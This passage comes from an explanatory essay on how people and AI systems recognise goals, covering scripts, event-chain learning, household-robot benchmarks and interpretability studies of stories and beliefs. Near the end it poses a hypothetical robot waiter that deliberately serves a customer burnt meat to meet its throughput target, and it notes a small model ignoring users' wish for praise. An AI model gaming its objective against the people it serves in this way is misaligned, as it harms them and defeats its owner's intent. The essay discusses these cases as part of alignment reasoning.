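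Critics of such experiments argue that babies may simply connect a hand with a particular toy, or look longer for some reason unrelated to goals. Looking times can't rule this out completely. But the experiments with circles and those with hands would each need a different explanation of this kind, whereas an early ability to recognise goals explains both.

The babies' ability to recognise goals is also very limited. The toy and the larger circle were in full view, and the babies only had to notice what the movement was for. They couldn't have explained why a man who wants to be chief supervisor buys arsenic, or why a customer leaves without paying. To do that, people need to know about jobs, poisons and bills, and scripts and causal knowledge are good ways to organise such facts. The evidence favours the view that understanding goals begins with inverse planning, and that adults add the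 combination of scripts, plans and causes that Schank and Abelson described.

Hutto's hypothesis is about a later stage, when children learn to explain actions by giving reasons. The studies of babies are compatible with it, but they rule out the stronger claim that people need stories to recognise goals at all.

### Does reading fiction help?

If children learn about reasons from stories, adults might also improve with practice. David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in 2013 that people who had just read a few pages of literary fiction did better on tests of understanding others than people who had read popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing. In the best known test, participants see photographs of people's eyes and choose the word that best describes what each person is thinking or feeling.

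Other researchers had trouble reproducing the result. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues tested nearly 800 people in 2016 and found no benefit from reading a single passage of literary fiction. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and one of Kidd and Castano's was among those that failed to replicate. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir combined the results of 14 experiments the same year and found that reading fiction did have a benefit, but only of about 0.15 of a standard deviation.

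People who have read a lot of fiction over their lives do tend to score somewhat better on such tests. Fiction may have taught them something, or people who are already good at understanding others may enjoy novels more.

None of this strongly supports Bruner or Hutto, but it isn't much of a test of Hutto's hypothesis either. Adults have already learned how beliefs and desires combine into reasons, and choosing a word for someone's expression doesn't require them to explain what that person did. A fairer test would follow young children who hear different numbers of stories about people's reasons but have similar conversations with adults, and see which children can explain why John walked out.

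## Whether scripts can handle situations nobody wrote down

At the end of a dinner party, a guest asks a household robot to fetch her coat. The coats are on a bed upstairs, and a small boy has fallen asleep on hers.

A script for fetching coats would cover most of the robot's task. Its scenes would be finding the right coat, picking it up, carrying it downstairs and handing it over. One entry condition would be that nothing stops the robot from picking up the coat. That condition isn't met when a child is sleeping in the way, and the script has no next step unless a programmer has written a path for that case, as SAM's programmers did for customers who leave early.

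Analyzing the guest's goal gives the robot more options. If she is cold, a blanket might do. If she wants the phone in her coat pocket, the robot could bring only the phone. If she is going home, she needs the coat, and the robot could wait, ease it out slowly or lift the boy off. A planner that considered only her goal would treat the boy as another object to move and choose the quickest of these.

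To choose well, the robot also needs to know how each option would affect the boy and whoever has to get him back to sleep. He hasn't asked for anything, so the robot can't learn what he needs from anyone's request. The guest probably doesn't know he is there and might be happy to wait if she did, so the robot should probably go back and tell her. But if she is his mother, she may be about to wake him anyway.

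Critics of scripts expect such cases to keep arising. A programmer who thinks of the sleeping child may not think of a sleeping cat, or of another guest who has put on the wrong coat. Dreyfus's regress argument implies that no list of exceptions could be complete. Defenders reply that machines can learn scripts from text and combine the ones they have. Learning more scripts would help a robot with more kinds of errands, but the robot upstairs needs to change a script it already has.

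### Following a protagonist through the news

Raymond Mooney and Gerald DeJong wrote a program in 1985 that learned schemas by analysing causes in stories, but for two decades few researchers followed them. Chambers and Jurafsky's *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains* (2008) tried a statistical method on about a million news articles.

Their program followed one person, the protagonist, through each article and collected the verbs that had this person as subject or object. It assumed that two events were more likely to belong together if the same person took part in both. The program scored each pair by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict:

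pmi(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

P(*a*, *b*) is the number of times *a* and *b* occur as a pair with a common participant, divided by the total number of event pairs with a common participant. P(*a*) and P(*b*) measure how common each event is by itself.

Suppose "X pleaded" and "convicted X" each make up one event in a thousand. By chance, they would form one pair in a million. If they form 20 pairs in a million, the score is log 20, or about 3. "X said" might occur with "X pleaded" even more often, but it is so common that nearly as many pairs would occur by chance, so the score would be close to zero.

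To extend a chain, the program added up each candidate event's scores with the events already in the chain. For a chain containing "X pleaded", "X admits" and "convicted X", the program's highest-scoring suggestion was "sentenced X", followed by "paroled X" and "fired X". Being fired isn't a step in a trial, though people with convictions do lose their jobs.

Chambers and Jurafsky tested the method by removing one event from a news story and having the program rank possible replacements. Over 740 tests, the program ranked the correct verb 1,160th on average out of about 9,000. A program that counted verbs in the same article, without following a protagonist, ranked it 1,826th. Following the protagonist helped, but a robot couldn't choose its next action from such a ranking. The test was very hard, and the researchers didn't claim that people could solve it.

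A separate program learned which events usually come first. It ranked a story's real order above a random one 75% of the time, and 89% of the time when the story had at least ten ordered pairs of events. Obituaries caused some odd results, such as a chain about employment that also included being born, graduating and dying, with some of the events in the wrong order.

Chambers and Jurafsky left the preconditions and side effects in Schank's scripts to future work, and a robot fetching a coat needs to know both. Their event chains might show that people who fetch coats then hand them over, but not that the coat has to be free or that taking it could wake someone.

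In 2009 they extended the method to schemas with several roles. An example in lecture slides by Jurafsky has roles for a suspect, the police, a judge and a prosecutor. Such a schema can represent one person's action as something that happens to another. But the sleeping boy would get a role only if articles about coats often mentioned children.

### The steps that texts omit

Journalists and bloggers, like the storytellers Riedl described, leave out what their readers already know. *Script Acquisition* (Wanzare, 2019) gives the example of a blogger who looks for somewhere to eat, finds one restaurant full and chooses another. The post then describes four dishes, including two kinds of tripe, as well as beer and tea, but doesn't mention sitting down, ordering or paying. A program that learned from enough posts like this might conclude that eating tripe is a more typical part of a restaurant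 visit than paying.

The plot graphs learned from crowd-written stories were one response to this problem. Wanzare similarly paid people to list the steps of 40 everyday activities, and collected 100 lists for each. Like Scheherazade, Wanzare's program had to group descriptions of the same step. For an airline passenger, "walk up the ramp" and "enter the plane" can mean the same thing, though they share few words. Wanzare therefore had people match a small share of the descriptions to guide the program. The program also allowed some steps to occur in either order, such as heating the oven and greasing the cake tin.

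On a test with ten activities, the program scored 0.76 out of 1 for recognising descriptions of the same step, compared with 0.72 for an earlier method. It scored 0.82 for putting steps in order, slightly less than the 0.84 of a neural network by Ashutosh Modi and Ivan Titov. In *Modeling Common Sense Knowledge via Scripts* (2017), Modi found that knowledge of scripts helped a program predict which person or thing a story would mention next, though people still predicted better.

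Each activity required about six and a half hours of paid work. To estimate how many activities a useful collection would need, Wanzare combined several collections into a list of 226 activities and had students compare it with 500 very short stories. Only 26.4% of the stories were mainly about an activity on the list, but Wanzare considered this encouraging because the cost per activity was moderate.

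Even when the list covered a story, one script wasn't always enough. In one story, Jessica pours her cereal, finds there is no milk, goes to the shop and comes home to eat. The list included scripts for both making breakfast and shopping for groceries. To connect them, a program has to recognise that she went shopping because she wanted milk for her breakfast. Combining scripts therefore depends on knowing what people want, as Schank and Abelson thought.

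### From learned scripts to written instructions

These programs are now mainly of historical interest, because language models can list the steps for almost any familiar activity. Their training text includes how-to pages, which state many of the steps that stories omit. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) extracted 351,000 procedures from 980,000 such pages and used 7,000 of them to test models. Each model received a goal, a list of resources and the number of steps to write. Another model checked the result for any mistake that would defeat the goal, and agreed with people's judgements about 80% of the time.

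Models learned early in training to write text that looked like a procedure, but they kept getting better at writing procedures that would work. They typically left out a necessary step, a time or a temperature. One model explained how to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment but omitted the 30 days in which the other owners can decide to buy it. The seller might not notice, because the waiting period benefits the other owners. A robot that takes the coat from under the boy makes a similar mistake.

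To test whether the models were reciting pages from their training, Chang and colleagues trained two models further on the source pages for some of the test procedures, showing them some pages up to ten times. The models became much better at predicting the text of those pages, but their scores for writing the procedures rose by at most 3.3 points for the smaller model and 6.1 for the larger. Remembering the exact page therefore helped only a little. The models could still have learned a common sequence from many similar pages, so the result doesn't show that they understood the reasons for the steps.

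### Repeating a routine or changing it

Until something changes, a robot that only repeats the usual sequence behaves like one that can adjust it. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the rules of a routine change. In their simulation, a model controls a household robot using pictures of its surroundings, what people say to it and records of earlier conversations.

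Some of the episodes take place during the Korean Lunar New Year, when the family tells the robot which customs to follow. In 11 of these, the researchers reversed a rule, for example by having the robot serve children before elders. Seven leading models passed 57 of 77 attempts under the original rules, and 56 of those 57 when the rules were reversed.

A model that repeated the usual custom would have failed after the reversal. The result is good evidence that these models can adjust a routine when someone gives them a new rule, although it comes from only a few episodes. The robot with the coat has a harder task, because nobody has told it that the usual routine no longer applies.

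*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had models discover hidden conditions by trial and error in 307 household tasks. A model asked to remove wrinkles from a suit might suggest an iron, then learn that the house doesn't have one. After proposing another plan, it might learn that the owner is worried about tools that get very hot. In the main test, each task had on average about 20 hidden limits on tools and 22 hidden preferences, and a model learned of one only by proposing a plan that broke it.

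GPT-5 did best of the ten models, producing an acceptable final plan for 68% of the tasks. Much stronger models are now available, so the kinds of mistakes are more informative than the score. Preferences were harder for the models to handle than missing tools, perhaps because one preference can rule out many methods at once. If an iron is missing, a plan could still use a steamer or a hairdryer, but a dislike of heat may rule out all three.

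Models also returned to methods they already knew were unacceptable. On average, they violated a known preference about once in every two tasks and a known limit on tools about three times in every ten. Reminding them of everything they had learned reduced the violations but hardly increased the number of acceptable plans. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a plan that respected every limit in 91% of the tasks, but only 35% of its final plans also passed checks that they were safe, practical and likely to work.

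A robot could make the same mistake with the coat. If it decides not to disturb the boy and never goes back downstairs, it leaves the guest waiting in the hall.

Written scripts can still help with these problems as training material. *CoScript* is a 2023 collection of scripts for goals with added conditions. A large model wrote the scripts, and the researchers filtered them. According to *ScEdit* (2025), smaller models that were trained on *CoScript* planned better under such conditions than large models of the time.

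### People who didn't ask for anything

Unlike a guest, a sleeping child can't object to a bad plan until it is too late. Kim and colleagues included a similar case, in which a man tells the robot that a blue cup contains wine. A young girl called Lily thinks it is juice and asks for some. To pass the test, the robot has to move the cup away, because Lily can still reach it if the robot only refuses.

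Every model in the study did worst on the set of episodes about requests that affect several people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on these, at 77%, compared with 84% across the whole benchmark. It attempted an appropriate response in 90% of these episodes, so some of its failures came from carrying out that response badly. GPT-4o, from 2024, passed only 13%, partly because it often wrote a reply without using the command for speaking.

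In other episodes, the best models from six developers were much better at remembering people's preferences and circumstances, where they passed 87% of episodes on average, than at reasoning about what people knew, believed or felt, where they passed 66%. So a robot that remembers which coat belongs to the guest may still fail to realise that she doesn't know about the boy.

Real households may be harder in some ways and easier in others. The researchers designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome, and another language model played the residents. In the coat example, the robot could reasonably wait, tell the guest or ask the boy's parents, and a real guest could suggest something else.

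Some side effects also depend on what happened earlier. *HygieneRoboBench* (2026) judges household plans against a history of which objects have touched each other. A robot that has just emptied the bin should clean its hands before picking up the coat, even though the guest's request is the same.

### Whose routines?

A model can adapt a routine to a home only if it has some information about what people there normally do. *From Rights to Rites* (2026) reports that people in some cultures may take unrequested help as a sign of care, while people in others find it intrusive. If a robot brought a guest her coat before she asked for it, she might find the gesture attentive or think her hosts wanted her to leave.

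In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to generate chains of everyday actions for five countries, in both English and the local language. Two native speakers for each country judged whether individual links between actions were specific to that country and whether whole chains made sense. The table shows the percentage of positive judgements.

| Country | Specific to the country, in English | Specific to the country, in the local language | Coherent chains, in English | Coherent chains, in the local language |
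|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 40 | Same language | 83 | Same language |
| China | 81 | 59 | 70 | 60 |
| Egypt | 57 | 13 | 96 | 90 |
| Japan | 73 | 56 | 43 | 64 |
| Indonesia | 40 | 42 | 72 | 74 |

Most of the Arabic material about Egypt was coherent but could have described life in many other countries. That isn't necessarily wrong, since only 40% of the material about England was specific to England. But the model produced much more specifically Egyptian material in English, so it evidently had information about Egypt that it didn't use in Arabic. Someone who asked for help in Arabic might therefore get a more generic routine than someone who asked the same question in English.

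Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, found a similar gap between fluency and cultural knowledge. Asking questions in Igbo, which is spoken mainly in south-eastern Nigeria, mostly made the models' language worse, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed better knowledge of the culture. The researchers also warned that a model can do well on multiple-choice questions by matching patterns, which is a reason to prefer tests that require it to produce or change a routine.

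Written records of a culture may not fully solve the problem. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), models had to identify features of rituals that ethnographers had described. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B scored only about 0.4 out of 1, although on nearly every feature the models did better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. Newer models may do better in all these studies, but they will still have less text to learn from where people have written little about their routines.

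### Whether "script" is still the right word

SAM's coverage depended on whether a programmer had written the relevant script and its exceptions, while a language model's depends more on whether it receives the important facts and recognises why they matter. A current model would probably advise against waking the boy if someone described the scene. The robot, however, has to notice him under the coats, realise the guest doesn't know he is there, and keep her request in mind while it decides what to do.

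Machines learned to deal with cases nobody had written down, as the defenders of scripts said they could, but the critics were right that no stock of fixed scripts would be enough. The machines instead learned to produce and revise a sequence when they need one. This is closer to Schank's later theory, in which people build routines from smaller pieces, although researchers didn't have to define the pieces for language models.

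Researchers still use the word "script". *ScEdit* distinguishes narrative scripts, which describe events as a story, from goal-oriented scripts, which list the steps towards a goal. The word suits a model's list of steps for fetching a coat, but it poorly describes the ability to change that list because a child is asleep. That ability also requires knowledge of goals, causes and other people.

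## Whether language models represent stories and characters' goals

If someone asks a current language model why John left the restaurant, it will almost certainly mention the burnt hamburger. SAM could explain John's behavior too, using a stored chain of events that anyone could inspect, but nobody wrote such a chain for a language model. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether models answer questions about characters' goals correctly and whether the network represents anything like a story when they do. Correct answers alone don't show how a model reached them, because a program can sometimes pass a test of story understanding without reading the story.

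### Endings that gave themselves away

Nasrin Mostafazadeh and colleagues introduced the Story Cloze Test in 2016. A program reads four sentences of an everyday story and chooses between two endings, only one of which makes sense. If John's hamburger is burnt in the fourth sentence, the endings might be that he leaves without eating or that he asks for another one exactly like it. The designers expected programs to need some grasp of causes and motives. The best program they tried was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

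In 2017, Roy Schwartz and colleagues built a simple program that got more than 70% of the answers right by looking only at the endings. The writers had used slightly different words and lengths for sensible and senseless endings, and the program learned to recognise the difference. A high score on the original test is therefore weak evidence that a program understands anyone's goals. Researchers later collected new endings with fewer of these clues.

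### One changed detail

Vallurupalli, Erk and Ferraro (2024), in *SAGA*, used stories that make questions harder to answer from surface clues. They took five-sentence stories, along with versions that other writers had changed as little as possible. In one original, a man called Manny tries to save a life and succeeds. In one altered version, he does something that suggests a different goal. In two others, he still wants to save a life, but the outcome and his likely next steps are different.

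People recruited online described each character's overall goal, judged whether the character had achieved it and predicted what the character would do next. They also judged whether a goal from the original story still applied in the altered version. The goal still applied in about 90% of cases, so the difficulty for a model was spotting the exceptions. GPT-4 scored 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed exceptions and false alarms. Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model, scored 0.76 after further training on the dataset.

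The larger models also tended to predict a next action that fit the original story rather than the altered one. Vallurupalli and colleagues thought memorisation might be partly responsible, since some of the original stories were in Flan-T5's training data. These models are several generations old, so their scores are out of date. The method is still good, because noticing what changed for Manny in the story is the same task that the robot with the coat faces in a house.

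### Choosing a motive

*MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses longer descriptions of a person and a situation. Some questions ask for the motive behind an action, some ask for the action a motive would lead to, and the hardest ask for both. GPT-4o scored highest of 29 models, with 80.9%. It scored 92% on scenarios about why people buy things, but only 77% on those based on blogs or invented people.

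Reasoning step by step lowered most of the models' scores, including GPT-4o's, which fell to 76.3%. Yong and colleagues concluded that the models favored the most logical motive, whereas people chose the one that best suited the situation.

*MultivationBench* (2026) tested newer models on harder material, following characters' motives through multimodal stories, which don't rely on text alone. The best model answered every question correctly in only 0.80% of the stories, but this measure is extremely strict. Gemini 3 Flash gave a fully correct answer to about 35% of the questions. If mistakes were unrelated to one another, a model with that success rate would get through a five-question story without an error only about once in 180 attempts. The low figure therefore doesn't show that models lose track of a character as the story goes on.

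What a character does also depends on what the character knows. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored around 0.7 on tracking characters' knowledge, while people scored 0.92. The models were also poor at distinguishing sound stories from stories with logical errors. Gemini 3 Pro caught 86% of the faulty stories but accepted only 28% of the sound ones. Developers have released stronger models since, so the gap may be smaller now.

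Some of the best results for a more recent model come from computer work instead of stories. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), models examined the steps of AI agents using a computer and identified the sub-goal behind each step. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.0%, compared with 98.4% for people. It was less good at recognising attempts that could not succeed. Human annotators marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, but GPT-5.6 Sol marked only 5.1% when it reasoned for longest.

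### Kinder than human readers

Some of the newest models differ from people in a more specific way. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in October 2026. The models read about Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Depending on the version, Bauer keeps quiet, tells the clinic's compliance office, tells the authorities or goes to a national newspaper. The models then rated on a six-point scale how much Bauer wanted to do his duty, help others, benefit himself or harm others.

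Whenever Bauer reported the fraud, all four models gave him higher ratings than human readers did for caring about helping others, by between 0.59 and 1.59 points. They also rated him less selfish and less spiteful than the readers did, although the difference was sometimes as small as 0.1 points.

Wu and Shi also tried a similar story about an insurance employee called Stephan, in which readers explained his behavior in their own words. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues, depending on the version. Gemma 4 12B, a smaller model, mentioned such a wish in at most 1% of its answers. When they added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, that figure rose to between 55% and 93%.

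Gemma could evidently infer spite, but only when given a reason to. In terms of inverse planning, the models seem to start with a lower prior for bad motives than people do, and to revise it readily when given evidence. An assistant with that bias might be slow to suspect the customer who came for a free meal.

Bauer is fictional and the story doesn't reveal why he acted, so it would be too strong to call the models' answers wrong. *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) classifies characters' motivation as a matter on which readers can reasonably differ. It surveys 78 tests and estimates that they cover only 27% of the tasks involved in understanding narratives well, partly because so many tests accept only one answer. A score for inferring motives therefore partly measures agreement with most readers.

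### Plots in which everyone needs a reason

A model that understands characters' motives should be able to write a plot in which every character has a motive. Wang and Kreminski (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, using problems that earlier researchers had designed for planning programs. In one, the story must end with King Jafar married to Princess Jasmine and the genie of a magic lamp dead. A dragon has the lamp, only Aladdin can kill the dragon, and Jafar can give Aladdin orders. As with Riedl and Young's planner, the plot must give each character motives.

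OpenAI's o1 solved this problem in about 14 of 30 attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 15 and GPT-4o in none. The first two models succeeded every time on a simpler problem about a secret agent with only one aim, so they could plan a sequence of actions that worked. They had difficulty giving every character a reason to act. In one kind of failure, Aladdin kills the dragon because it threatens him, then takes the lamp and casts a spell, though the plot gives him no reason to.

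The models often relied on motives that nothing in the plot had established, although o1 rarely invented a path that wasn't on the secret agent's map. Wang and Kreminski suggested that this reliance on unstated motives comes from learning from stories, which seldom spell out every intention. That is plausible, and it makes the failure look less serious, because readers also have to supply motives that the text omits to explain why John left. Supplying them is useful for reading, but this task prohibited it. Both of the better models are now long out of date, so their success rates don't indicate what current models can do.

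### Time and cause

Understanding a goal can depend on something as small as a verb form. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a story in which Rob does the dishes while Alisha waters the plants, and several sentences later there is a loud noise. Readers are more likely to blame the noise on Rob if they read "Rob was washing the dishes" than if they read "Rob washed the dishes", because in the first case he may still be at the sink and in the second he has probably finished.

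In a related test, the models read that a character either "ran" or "was running" down the stairs, then judged whether a statement about where she ended up was true. With "ran", they accepted 88% of the time that she was downstairs, the same rate as people. With "was running", they accepted only 18% of the time that she was *not* downstairs, compared with 71% for people. They seem to have defaulted to the usual outcome, much as SAM did. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the test shows a weakness in older models.

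*From Document Layout to Causal Topology* (October 2026) reported that its model reached 75.7% accuracy on questions about time and cause in complex narratives, 16.5% ahead of the previous best method. The model is small, with about 8.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Its designers built it specifically for causal reasoning, so the score is better evidence that a small network can learn this skill than that general models already have it.

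### Parts of a network that respond to stories

Researchers can study how a model produces its answers by finding parts of the network that are active when it processes stories, then switching them off. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*.

They first measured "narrativity", or how much a text is like a story, as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5. Agency is high when a passage follows one or two central characters who act and experience things, event sequencing is high when events clearly follow one another in time, and world building is high when a reader can imagine being there. Three other language models rated 13,530 short passages, from fables and memoirs to legal contracts. The models' ratings agreed closely with people's on a smaller set.

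Liu and colleagues then examined attention heads, neurons and features. Attention heads move information between words, and neurons are individual units in the network's other main layers. Features are patterns in the network's activity that a separate program, called a sparse autoencoder, had learned to pick out. The researchers averaged each component's activity over each passage and calculated how closely this average correlated with the passage's narrativity. They selected the components with a correlation of at least 0.5, which included 2,529 features in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama, less than 1% of the features available in each model.

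A component might pass this test by responding to something that merely accompanies stories. The researchers therefore switched off the selected components and measured how much worse each model became at predicting the next word in 394 human-rated passages that they had not used for the selection. If the components help a model process stories, this damage should increase with narrativity. For the features, the correlation between damage and narrativity was between 0.83 and 0.86 in all three models, and close to zero when the researchers switched off the same number of features at random. The results were also strong for neurons but weak for attention heads.

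Removing the features also changed what Gemma and Llama wrote. The agency ratings of their text fell by 1.86 and 1.53 points, compared with 0.36 and 0.06 after random removal, and the models sometimes wrote an explanation when asked for a story.

The researchers then gave both models several tests, including a later multilingual version of the Story Cloze Test. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the scores changed than they did after random removal.

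| Test | Gemma: original score | Gemma: change | Llama: original score | Llama: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story completion, English | 82.7% | −9.1 | 85.0% | −6.4 |
| Story completion, Russian | 74.7% | −7.6 | 76.2% | −0.7 |
| Story completion, Chinese | 73.3% | −5.0 | 76.4% | +0.2 |
| Story completion, Hindi | 63.7% | −5.3 | 68.0% | −1.2 |
| Causes and effects in personal blogs | 42.6% | −2.8 | 81.2% | −1.6 |
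| Elementary science | 69.4% | +2.6 | 86.9% | −0.3 |

The science results make it unlikely that the features are simply important for everything. Gemma's performance also fell in other languages, even though the researchers had chosen the features using only English texts. Llama's performance showed a clear drop only in English.

The features explain only part of the models' success at story completion. Guessing would score 50%, so in English Gemma lost a little over a quarter of its lead over guessing, and Llama lost less than a fifth. The models must have chosen most of their endings by some other means, or had other components that could replace the features.

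### Agents before events

The researchers divided the features into three groups, according to whether they most closely followed agency, event sequencing or world building. They then switched off one group at a time and asked the models for stories. The table shows how many points each rating fell, which is the most relevant result for goals.

| Features switched off | Number of features | Fall in agency | Fall in event sequencing | Fall in world building |
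|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: agency | 1,016 | 2.48 | 1.96 | 1.60 |
| Gemma: events | 549 | 1.19 | 1.55 | 0.92 |
| Gemma: world | 964 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| Llama: agency | 416 | 2.38 | 2.02 | 1.57 |
| Llama: events | 414 | 0.99 | 1.59 | 0.91 |
| Llama: world | 381 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

In both models, removing the agency features damaged the sequence of events more than removing the event features did. Gemma had almost twice as many agency features as event features, which might explain its result, but the two groups were nearly equal in Llama, so their size can't explain the result there.

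This suggests that these models organise a story's events around the character who experiences them, more than they fit characters into a ready-made sequence. That would be closer to Schank and Abelson's full theory than to scripts alone, and would help explain why Chambers and Jurafsky's program predicted events better when it followed a protagonist.

However, the agency features may do more to determine what kind of text Llama writes than to connect one event to the next. Llama's original story about repairing a bicycle described a rider who swerves to avoid a car and falls off. Without the agency features, Llama instead gave advice, writing that repairing a bicycle requires patience and that the first step is to identify the problem. Advice usually has fewer events than a story.

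Agency in this study also doesn't mean having a goal, because a passage can get a high rating for following one person throughout, whatever that person wants. A feature might therefore count as an agency feature by responding to names and pronouns. When the researchers removed Llama's event features, it wrote about a boy called John who has a flat tyre and wants to ride his bicycle and go to the park, but doesn't get anywhere. This is only one example, but it shows that a model can keep mentioning what a character wants after most of the plot has gone.

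Some of the features seem to have little to do with stories. One of Gemma's responds to punctuation and sentence endings, according to its automatically generated description, yet its activity had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity. Features with almost identical punctuation descriptions appeared in all three groups. Perhaps stories tend to have shorter sentences than contracts and academic articles, and so more full stops. The automatic descriptions are often unreliable, but they are a good reason not to treat every selected feature as part of a model's representation of stories.

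The models are also small and old. GPT-2 Small appeared in 2019 and the other two in 2024, so larger current models may organise stories differently. Liu and colleagues also warn that it would be circular to test whether models make sense of the world by giving them story tasks, and then conclude from the results that they use narrative to do so. A better test would be to remove the features and see whether the model also gets worse at explaining people's actions that aren't presented as a story.

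### Who believes what

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found a more exact mechanism. In their stories, two characters each fill a different container with a drink, such as beer or coffee. Neither knows what the other has done unless the story says they can see each other. The model has to answer what one of them believes is in a particular container.

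The models they studied, including Llama-3-70B, appear to do this in steps. As a model reads, it labels each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second. It stores the character's and container's labels with the drink that belongs to them. When a question mentions a character and a container, the model uses their labels to find the position of the right drink, then uses that position to retrieve the word. The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback. If the story says that one character can see the other, a further lookback adds what the first character has learned.

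To check this, the researchers interrupted Llama when it was about to answer "coffee", the second drink in its story. They replaced part of its internal activity with activity from another story, in which the correct answer was "tea" and came first. When they did this at some layers of the network, Llama answered "beer", the first drink in its own story. The transplanted activity must therefore have carried the answer's position rather than the word itself. The effect was consistent across 80 cases, although the researchers used only stories that Llama already answered correctly.

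The result is a little like one of Minsky's frames, with slots for a character, a container and its contents, except that the model makes it for a single story. It includes no reason for anyone to want beer. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) argues that tests of this sort, which resemble the one about Maxi's biscuits, come close to just testing whether a model can track where things are and who has seen them. It recommends giving models a full record of these facts first. The questions they still get wrong are better candidates for testing whether they understand beliefs and intentions.

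### Motives inside a model

Wu and Shi studied characters' goals more directly by looking inside Gemma 4 12B. They wanted to know whether the model internally represented Dr Bauer's motive as spite but had learned not to report it. They trained probes, simple programs that read a network's activity, on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the reason for the person's action. They then applied the probes just before Gemma rated Bauer's motives, and put the probes' readings and Gemma's ratings on the same scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposing one.

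| Motive, when Bauer reports within the clinic | Inside the model | In its rating |
|---|---|---|
| Doing his duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Benefiting himself | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Harming others | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For the two selfish or hostile motives, the difference between the columns was negligible, so Wu and Shi found no sign of hidden suspicion. But Gemma's ratings attributed much more virtue to Bauer than the probes detected inside the model.

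The pattern that the probes detected affects Gemma's ratings. When Wu and Shi shifted the model's activity in the direction linked to harm, its ratings for harm rose to the human level. Its ratings for selfishness and for helping others also rose, so Gemma doesn't seem to store each motive separately. A probe can miss anything that the network represents in a different form. Wu and Shi examined only one model this way, and outsiders can't look inside Claude to see whether the same explanation applies.

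Still, a sentence that gave Bauer a reason for resentment raised both the internal signal for harm and the rating. This is hard to explain if the model only repeats what people usually write about whistleblowers. The model's representation of what this particular character wanted changed with the story.

### Goals in code and conversation

Other researchers have looked for goals in the model's own tasks. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B programming tasks with several parts, such as checking a list for palindromes. They could usually use the activity of 122 attention heads to describe the next part before the model began to write it. They then transplanted that activity into the model while it worked on a program in another language, which usually made it write different code for the same operation.

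The model had therefore represented what it was about to do separately from the exact steps, as Schank's bear has to in an unfamiliar forest. It apparently didn't maintain that representation throughout. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it instead keeps going back to the instructions and comparing them with what it has written so far. The result shows that a network trained on text can represent a goal without a fixed script for achieving it, but not that a model represents a character's goals in the same way.

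Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied how language models represent the goals of the people who write to them. In his tests, someone presents a birdhouse they have built, and their final message is the same whether they want praise or criticism. Only an earlier remark differs. Using a probe, Kwon could identify which they wanted from the internal activity of all six small models. This usually worked even when the person only hinted at it, for instance by mentioning that the birdhouse was a present for their mother. Yet three of the models often gave unrequested feedback to people who wanted praise. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, followed that wish only 65% of the time, although the probe identified it in every case.

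## Whether a system that understands human goals will act on them

Qwen2.5-3B is a small model, and it may have criticised the birdhouse only because it lacked the skill to respond well. But a far more capable system could still work out exactly what a person wants and then do something else, like the robber in the liquor store.

### Knowing without caring

Suppose a restaurant owner programs a robot waiter to serve as many customers an hour as possible. The robot learns that John hates burnt meat, and that customers who get burnt meat leave early and free their tables. It then serves John burnt meat because it knows he will hate it and leave.

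The owner could add an instruction to do whatever she really meant, once the robot is clever enough to work that out. But she has to write this instruction, like the others, before the robot is clever enough to correct her mistakes. If she defines "what I meant" badly, the robot may later recognise the error but have no reason to fix it.

This is a sound argument against expecting good conduct to follow automatically from intelligence, but it is less clear how well it applies to language models, because nobody writes their aims by hand. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that a system can know what honesty is without being moved by it, which people sum up as "the genie knows but doesn't care". But he thinks the order of learning matters. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human writing, so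 they are available when later training shapes its motives. Evolution couldn't have given early humans the aim of passing on their genes, because they had no concept of genes.

Carlsmith still finds it plausible that models' motives are quite strange. If he is right, a model's understanding of people makes it easier to teach the model a good goal but doesn't replace that teaching.

### Stories that give reasons

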